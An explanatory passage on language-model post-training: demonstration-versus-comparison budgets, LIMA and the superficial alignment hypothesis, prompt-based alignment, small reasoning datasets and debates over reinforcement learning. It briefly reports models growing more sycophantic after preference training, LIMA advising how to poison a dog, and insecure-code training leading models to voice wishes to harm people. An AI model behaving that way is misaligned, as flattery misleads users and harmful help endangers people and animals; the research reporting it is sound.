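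The number of comparisons worth collecting also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters using 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. With ordinary RLHF, doubling the comparisons raised the score from 0.71 to 0.90. With joint learning, which trains the reward model on demonstrations as well as comparisons, the score rose only from 1.17 to 1.19, which is within the variation between runs. Joint learning with 5,000 comparisons therefore scored higher than RLHF with 10,000.

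Li and colleagues' run with a 7-billion-parameter model used 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons, roughly the reverse of the three-to-one ratio in favour of comparisons. They did not hold the total fixed, so their results can't show which ratio is best. The results do suggest that comparisons are less urgent when demonstrations also help to train the reward model.

### What recent open models use

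Developers of recent open models have used far more demonstrations than comparisons. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 comparisons in the published datasets for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3. An Arabic–English model described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) was trained on about 2.94 million demonstrations and 195,000 comparisons. In 2023, Meta used far more comparisons than demonstrations for Llama 2.

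| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Demonstrations per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | over 1.4 million | 0.02 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2.15 million | 260,000 | 8 |
| Arabic–English model (2026) | 2.94 million | 195,000 | 15 |

These mixes are consistent with the budget experiments, because the developers were solving a different problem. Meta paid people for both kinds of data and stopped buying demonstrations when its model wrote about as well as its annotators. Developers can now generate demonstrations with other models and reuse public collections at little cost, so they have less reason to limit how many they use. A general assistant also needs demonstrations of many different skills. And the 260,000 comparisons, though the smaller part of the mix, are 13 times the largest total budget that Raghavendra and colleagues tested.

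The comparisons have become cheaper too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that about 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs came from the method of Geng and colleagues, which needs no judge because it always prefers the stronger model's answer. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and 10,000 covered longer conversations. These cheaper comparisons may have made the model more sycophantic. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and training on the unjudged pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the judged pairs alone.

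*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on comparisons built from answers that were no longer useful as demonstrations. The developers paired these answers with even worse ones, and DPO on the pairs improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT had achieved. A developer in that position would waste money by buying more demonstrations of the same quality, whatever the best ratio was at the start.

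## Why do some researchers think fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities?

Touvron and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on 27,540 demonstrations in 2023. That same year, Zhou, Liu and colleagues, another team at Meta, got a capable assistant from 1,000. In *LIMA* (2023), they took this as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

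On this view, a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France by listing other capitals may well have learned that the answer is Paris. Its training text contained lists, quizzes, arguments and helpful replies, and fine-tuning only has to make it respond to questions with helpful replies. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough, and LIMA tested this prediction.

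### One thousand demonstrations

The researchers started from LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, and used SFT alone, without comparisons or reinforcement learning.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
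| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing set of tasks | 50 | 92 |

According to their list of sources, Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 examples by hand and took another 50 from an existing dataset, lightly editing some. Their introduction says they wrote all 250. The first four rows make up the 750 examples from websites. WikiHow articles are long, so they supply more than half of all the answer text.

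The researchers took the highest-scoring questions from each Stack Exchange community, along with the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They hand-picked the Reddit stories from the most upvoted posts. They kept to one tone in their own answers, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Votes are human judgements of which answers are better, so people's preferences had already shaped much of LIMA's data, even though the model was never trained on comparisons.

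During training, the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which normally indicates overfitting, but the model's answers improved. The researchers therefore ignored the loss and chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts.

### How LIMA compared with GPT-4

The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 from a second group within the team and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and decided whether either was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The other models were the versions available in April 2023.

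The 43% includes ties, so it does not mean that LIMA was nearly as good as GPT-4. A model that never beat GPT-4 but tied with it 43% of the time would get the same figure. Crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. With 300 prompts the standard error is about 3 points, so GPT-4's lead is not due to chance. The result does show that, on everyday requests, people often saw no important difference between a model tuned on very little data and the best one then available.

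The test also favoured the qualities that are easy to teach, according to the hypothesis. Many of the prompts asked for advice, recipes, letters or stories, where tone and layout matter a lot, and the crowd workers chose whichever answer satisfied them more. Gudibande and colleagues found that such judges can miss inaccuracy behind a confident style. Lambert writes in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, on his blog Interconnects, that a few thousand demonstrations can raise a model's scores on chat tests, but the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He gives this as the reason Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone.

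LIMA's win over DaVinci003 doesn't show that demonstrations work better than RLHF, since OpenAI had started from a different base model. Alpaca 65B was a fairer comparison because the researchers made it by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 machine-generated demonstrations. People preferred LIMA's answers to Alpaca's more often than the reverse, so in this case 1,000 carefully prepared demonstrations worked better than 52,000 lower-quality ones.

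Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. Half were excellent, 38% were acceptable and 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. When they tested 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 20% of the answers failed. They acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

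To find out what made the small dataset work, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had GPT-3.5 rate the helpfulness of the resulting models' answers from 1 to 6.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of quality by comparing training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed its filters with training on 2,000 that had not. The filtered set led to scores about half a point higher. To test diversity, the paper compared the filtered set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all answer "how to" questions. Stack Exchange led to significantly higher scores, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Increasing the quantity of filtered Stack Exchange answers up to sixteenfold did not improve scores.

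The last result is the most important one for the hypothesis, but the grading scale makes it hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 was instructed to give a 5 to an answer that was complete, detailed and insightful but badly organised, and a 6 to one that also had a clear structure with headings or lists. This scale left little room to show any knowledge a model gained from the extra examples. Those examples may also have added little variety, because all the examples came from a single site.

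Another experiment is harder to explain without abilities from pretraining. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single questions and answers, yet it could hold a conversation to some extent, failing in 15 of 42 turns across ten live chats. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the examples and fine-tuned the base model again from the start. The new version failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach a model how conversation works. More likely, the base model had already learned this from the many conversations in its pretraining text, and the dialogues taught it when to use what it had learned.

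Six examples with required structures, such as a product page with fixed headings, had a similar effect. LIMA could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user asked for, though none of the six examples was a marketing plan.

The training set also included 13 harmful or hostile prompts, which the researchers had answered with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 in which the user meant harm. It struggled particularly when the intention was implied. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. We can't tell from the 80% how much the 13 refusals contributed, because there is no matching score for a model trained on only the other 987 examples. We also can't tell whether the effect of such training lasts.

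### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

LIMA's evidence about what fine-tuning does is indirect, because it comes from how little data fine-tuning needs. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, directly compared models before and after tuning. They had a tuned model, such as the chat version of Llama 2, answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

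The base model ranked the token chosen by the fine-tuned model first in 77.7% of positions, and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly had to do with style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". In a question about dog breeds, the base model already ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first. The two models differed less later in an answer. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could often complete the answer by itself.

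These percentages make the models look more alike than their answers would be. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. To produce the same answer on its own, it would have to match the tuned model's choice at every token. At 77.7% per token, the chance of matching ten in a row is only about 8% if the matches are independent. A single token can also reverse an answer, as "no" does in "There is no benefit in eating socks". Even "cannot", which may seem like a stylistic token, can decide whether the model helps someone commit a crime.

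### Tuning a model with a prompt

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing the model. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before every question. The text contains general rules for an assistant and three sample answers, including one about renewable energy and a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers are warm, often list numbered points, and end with a summary. The researchers used OpenAI's models to grade the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

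| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For the smallest Llama model, three examples in the prompt closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the base model and Meta's chat version. For the other two models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned version. Since a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, the base models must already have been able to write such answers. Open models, with or without URIAL, still trailed OpenAI's in coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say those tasks may need fine-tuning.

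URIAL did less well in a wider test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) applied it to more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations marked out of 10. The developers' tuned versions usually scored higher, especially when the base model was strong. With Llama 3 70B, URIAL scored 7.71 on the first turn and 5.09 on the second, while Meta's tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51.

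Some of the second-turn gap arose because URIAL's examples contain only one question each. When the researchers extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from the settings for choosing tokens. With the temperature at zero and a penalty for repetition, a Mistral base model given no examples scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. Fine-tuned models did well with almost any settings. One effect of fine-tuning is therefore to make good answers reliable, when in the base model they were only the most likely answers.

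In their most revealing test, they deleted the questions from the examples and left only the three answers. Mistral scored 6.94, almost as high as with the full examples. When they instead paired each question with an answer to a different kind of request, the score fell to 4.13, well below the score with no examples. An answer without its question can show a model what a good answer looks like, but it can't teach the model how to answer that question. The results therefore fit the hypothesis well, at least for the kinds of question in MT-Bench.

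### Looking inside the models

A base model's answers may also fail to show what it has learned. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open base models and their fine-tuned versions with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. In every model, a probe could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still judged negated statements badly, and their fine-tuned versions did much better. These base models already had the information before fine-tuning but did not use it in their answers.

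Fine-tuning made the models less accurate on average at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes again separated the two kinds well. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the training data. The resulting model judged newspaper and textbook passages better, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed.

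For the models' representations of the text, Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fit a version of it in which fine-tuning changes how a model uses what it has learned, but not the idea that fine-tuning makes only surface changes, because in two models that he traced stage by stage, the parameters behind the change in authorship judgements were in the early layers, far from the output.

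### Small datasets for reasoning

In early 2025, two teams extended the argument from chat to competition mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, on long worked solutions.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They could also make the model reason longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait", after which it often found its own mistakes.

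| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, with "Wait" | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH500 is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, which was only one more of the 30 problems than training on the selected 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, so the choice of examples mattered a lot.

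Only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions reached the right answer. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning, and the model improved anyway. They suggest that it had already gained the ability to reason in pretraining and that the examples "just" activated that ability.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817 that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They chose solutions that explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH500.

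Ye and colleagues describe the AIME result as an improvement from 6.5%, but that was the score of the same Qwen model after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from another dataset had made it worse. The original model scored 16.5% in their tests, while Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7% for it. The improvement was large from either starting point, but on such a small test its size depends noticeably on how researchers measure the original model.

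Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by training the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as the Qwen2.5 model, whose pretraining included better mathematical and programming data. The older model reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. The same demonstrations led to very different results, as we would expect if demonstrations mainly bring out what a model has already learned.

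However, these experiments can't show when the model learned the abilities they brought out, because neither team started from a base model. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on millions of demonstrations, partly to improve its mathematics and logical reasoning, and then trained it with two stages of reinforcement learning. The teams added their 817 or 1,000 examples after this, so some of the abilities may have come from Alibaba's fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

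More data was also useful. The Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from R1 scored much higher on AIME, at 72.6%, though the different teacher may partly explain the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match that result.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the s1 result. It argues that pretraining limits how well a model can ever perform, and that no later training can bring out an ability the model didn't acquire then. The experiment doesn't show this, because even if a thousand examples only bring out existing abilities, a million might teach new ones. Researchers have since disputed the claim for both reasoning and new knowledge.

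### Does this make comparisons unnecessary?

If a small dataset is enough, fine-tuning needs to add little information. LIMA's answers, for example, came to about 685,000 tokens. If each token contained two bits that the base model could not have predicted, the total would be about 170 kilobytes. The model's parameters, at two bytes each, take up 130 gigabytes, nearly a million times as much.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured this more carefully with newer models and found a similar size. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program, including any data it needed, was enough to make a model perform well. They treat small datasets, prompts such as URIAL, and methods that train under 1% of a model's parameters as evidence that a short addition to a pretrained model can be enough for good performance.

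If a little information can greatly change how a model behaves, that information could come from comparisons as well as demonstrations. At one bit each, the 1.4 million comparisons used for Llama 2 contain at most 175 kilobytes, which is about as much as LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations contain on the estimate above.

The LIMA experiments didn't test this, because Zhou and colleagues never trained their model on comparisons. Their plateau shows only that more demonstrations of the same kind stopped helping. Comparisons can still make a model more likely to give a good answer that it already gives sometimes, and Meta's Llama 2 team found them useful even after it stopped buying demonstrations.

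Small datasets can be enough for reinforcement learning too, so needing few examples is not a particular reason to favor demonstrations. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training on 1,389 selected examples worked as well as or better than training on the full set of 8,523, as measured by several mathematics tests.

Later training can have large effects even if it adds little to a model. In the Interconnects post, Lambert accepts that this training mostly extracts and amplifies what a base model can already do, but he rejects the word "superficial". His team raised the average score of one open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by improving the later training while leaving most of pretraining unchanged.

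Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, propose a related idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a model learns to simulate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Fine-tuning would then bring out traits and values as well as a format. The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains, but it accounts for some otherwise puzzling results. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have gone on to express a wish to harm people, as if the code were evidence of a malicious author. The same training does not have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

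## Does the claim hold for reasoning and new knowledge?

LIMA tested the superficial alignment hypothesis on chat, where style matters a lot and judges can overlook mistakes. Mathematics is a stricter test because answers are right or wrong. News from after a model's pretraining is stricter still because the model can't have learned it during pretraining. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used both tests.

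They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on growing numbers of demonstrations. They trained separately for each of four skills: school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, following precise instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of demonstrations $D$ as a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

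For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The fitted curve gives an accuracy of 36% after 100 demonstrations, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 1.35 in mathematics but by only 1.10 in coding, where $b$ was 23.43.

The lack of a plateau counts against the idea that a small dataset is enough. But just 100 demonstrations gave the model more than half the accuracy it had after 7,500. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy would pass 100% at about 280,000 demonstrations.

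### Style first, then reasoning

To find out what the Llama 3 models learned from the later demonstrations, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers in mathematics and multihop questions by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 demonstrations, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling until the full training set was used.

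They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's less than 1%. Studies that rely on such judgements can therefore miss most of what a model learns from additional demonstrations.

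However, rising accuracy does not prove that a model has learned to reason in new ways. A base model that solves a problem in one try out of five can already solve it sometimes, and further demonstrations might only make it succeed more often. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively".

### News from after pretraining

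To test the claim on new knowledge, the researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. They wrote two questions about each event, one about the fact itself, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus), and one that required a further step, such as naming that artist's father.

The researchers tested the base model and a version first fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions with step-by-step answers. They then either fine-tuned each model on the events or put the relevant event in the prompt.

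| Model | How it got the news | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not at all | 8% | 12% |
| Base | Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% |
| Base | Prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Trained on reasoning | Not at all | 32% | 27% |
| Trained on reasoning | Fine-tuning | 81% | 55% |
| Trained on reasoning | Prompt | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning can add facts. The model was trained on the direct questions, so a high score on them may only reflect memorisation, but the two-step questions were new. Training on older questions also helped the model use the news, although it already had part of its lead over the base model before either was given any news.

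The result refutes the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. LIMA claimed only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which is compatible with a hundred added facts. Adding facts this way also has drawbacks. The models still invented details about the events, and Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts made a model less accurate on other questions.

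### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think much of this dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these terms with a length that researchers can measure, at least roughly.

A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ whose average score is at least $\delta$:

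$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same quantity when the program can also use a model whose parameters $\theta$ don't count towards the program's length. A program that solved 90% of school word problems by itself would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call a language model may need only a few lines of code and a prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task.

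In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many complex tasks. The researchers plot the best score they could reach at each program length instead of defining "short" or choosing a target score.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so they built programs of three kinds and measured those.

| What the program contains | What it does | Where it worked best |
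|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Puts the prompt before each question | Shortest programs |
| Training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | Medium lengths |
| A small set of added weights | Attaches the weights to the model, then answers | Longest programs |

The programs compress their text using the model's own predictions, so a demonstration adds little to a program's length if the model already predicts most of it well.

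Without any help, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. At that length the program probably contained a prompt. The code for such programs takes 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 bits for the prompt. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

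Other results look much less superficial. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter base model, needed a program of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. Storing all the model's parameters takes roughly that much space, so the program probably contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model.

All the measured lengths are upper bounds, and this one is almost certainly far above the true complexity. The fine-tuning data came to about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training should produce the same model, and it would be over a thousand times shorter than the measured length.

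### What later training changes

The researchers then gave the same tests to versions of SmolLM3 and OLMo3-7B that had completed their developers' full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For these models, lengthening the program beyond about $10^4$ bits hardly improved the score. The OLMo3-7B base model needed $5 \times 10^6$ bits to reach its best score in mathematics and $2.5 \times 10^7$ in following instructions. Later training therefore shortened the necessary program by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

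Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers had included training data for both tests in this later training, so the models had already been trained on the tasks. The later training was also large. SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of text. None of that text counts towards the program's length, because its effects are now part of the model.

Later training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, a score that none of the programs for the base model had reached. Unless a much better program exists, later training did more than make the base model's existing performance easier to reach.

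Finding a short program can also take a lot of data. The researchers trained on 395,000 examples to produce the added weights for mathematics, but only the weights count towards the length. A developer might have to buy a large dataset to find a program of a few kilobytes. Task complexity therefore measures how much a model has to change, but is a poor guide to how many demonstrations or comparisons the change will require.

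The other half of the hypothesis, that these tasks are complex without a model, is still an assumption. Testing it would require finding the shortest program that does school mathematics without a model.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line between superficial and deep changes by their place in the network. Most of a language model's layers combine information from across the text into a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer, a table of weights $W$, turns this list into a raw score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything else in a base model and learned only a correction to the output layer:

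$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h.$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to make the base model's probabilities match those of its tuned version as closely as possible. They counted whatever the corrected model could then do as superficial, because it still processed the text in the same way.

| Model | GSM8K: base → new output layer → fully tuned | Truthful, informative answers: base → new output layer → fully tuned |
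|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 4% → 14% → 23% | 34% → 66% → 68% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 7% → 23% → 32% | 23% → 55% → 71% |
| Mistral, 7B | 22% → 28% → 44% | 33% → 64% → 75% |
| Qwen, 3B | 64% → 67% → 72% | 40% → 65% → 74% |

The new output layer was enough to stop both Llama models giving seriously harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests. In mathematics, it closed about half of the gap for the Llama models and less for the others. In a problem about the total cost of some pastries, Llama with the new output layer set out the working as neatly as the tuned version and got all three subtotals right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

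Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is largely superficial for safety but goes deeper for reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the output layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line. When they added Chen and colleagues' method to their own comparison on OLMo3-7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than others they had found. Llama 2 7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, which take up 262 megabytes at two bytes each, while a prompt of a few hundred bytes can affect every layer.

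The reply is persuasive about the test's limits. A base model may have learned to do arithmetic in a way that no change to its output layer can bring out, much as Laubrock found information inside base models that they didn't use in their answers. But program length doesn't distinguish a short program that changes the style of an answer from one that changes how the model works out the content.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

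Researchers have similarly debated reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of tries and problem B in 2%, and reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. On a single try, the trained model averages 45%, compared with 3.5% for the base model. With 256 tries at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

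Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since the base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest school problems it could solve.

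A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions from R1, a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. In this comparison, demonstrations, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

Later studies found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model, when always choosing its most likely token, got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

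#### Gains hidden in the average

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k can hide new successes. In typical training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 tries, so more practice on it can't raise pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers its chances on other problems.

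The researchers tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. The model had no correct answers to copy, so it learned only by making its wrong answers less likely.

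The evidence for new abilities is modest. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some "unsolvable" problems were probably ones the model could solve, but rarely. The improved training method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a competition with 30 problems, a gain of three problems. On three larger tests, it raised pass@256 by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

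#### When the model has the parts but not the whole

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more common. If it has learned every step but never combines them, training may have nothing to reward. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

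Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both changes 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. Qu taught small models each operation separately, gave some of them demonstrations of the two combined, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The demonstrations made a difference for Qwen3-1.7B.

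| Demonstrations of combined operations | Pass@1, before → after reinforcement learning | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Without demonstrations of the combination, the model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them, and reinforcement learning did not help. With 100 demonstrations, reinforcement learning improved the model's results on single tries and also let it solve many more problems within 64 tries. By the 64-try measure, reinforcement learning widened what the model could do once demonstrations had made a few successes possible.

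A Gemma model was an exception, going from 0% to an average of 48% without any such demonstrations, apparently because it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems by itself. These are toy problems and very small models, but the results show how both sides can report sound experiments and reach opposite conclusions.

The kind of reward also matters. In another controlled setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that sparse rewards could not take a model beyond the limits of its starting point, but that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward could teach it behaviour it had almost never produced before. A reward model trained on comparisons gives every answer a graded score, including wrong ones, but its scores are less accurate than a check against a known solution.

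### Eliciting and creating abilities

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that people wrongly treat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a way to bring out old abilities and reinforcement learning as a way to discover new ones. They propose looking at a model's "accessible support", which is everything it can produce in practice within given limits on attempts, search and training. Under their definition, training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range.

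Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can elicit abilities the model already has or create new ones, depending on where the demonstrations come from. Demonstrations similar to the model's own answers mostly elicit existing abilities, while solutions from a stronger model or a long search may create new ones. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty mostly elicits existing abilities, because the penalty keeps the model close to what it already does.

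Li and Liu distinguish four cases. The model may already behave as desired most of the time, so that training only has to make it more consistent. It may do so rarely, in which case rewards can produce large gains that look like a new ability. It may need to complete a series of unlikely steps, as in a long proof, which calls for search, tools or rewards for partial progress. Or it may be unable to produce the behaviour at all until it gets new information.

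Their paper offers no experiments and no single way to measure accessible support, and its central distinction between creating an ability and eliciting one depends on how many tries the model gets. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer about socks once in a million tries, and training makes this its usual answer. Someone who can run only a hundred tries would say the training created an ability, while someone who can run ten million would say it elicited one, even though they agree on every fact about the model.

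The dispute between Raghavendra and colleagues and Vergara-Browne and colleagues is also mainly about definitions. Both found that a small amount of data often leaves a base model well short of its best score. Raghavendra and colleagues treat this as evidence against the hypothesis, which they take to mean that a few examples are enough to reach that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask only whether a short program can reach a good score. The argument over the output layer is similar. Nobody disputes that a gap remains in mathematics, but there is disagreement about whether deeper changes can still be superficial.

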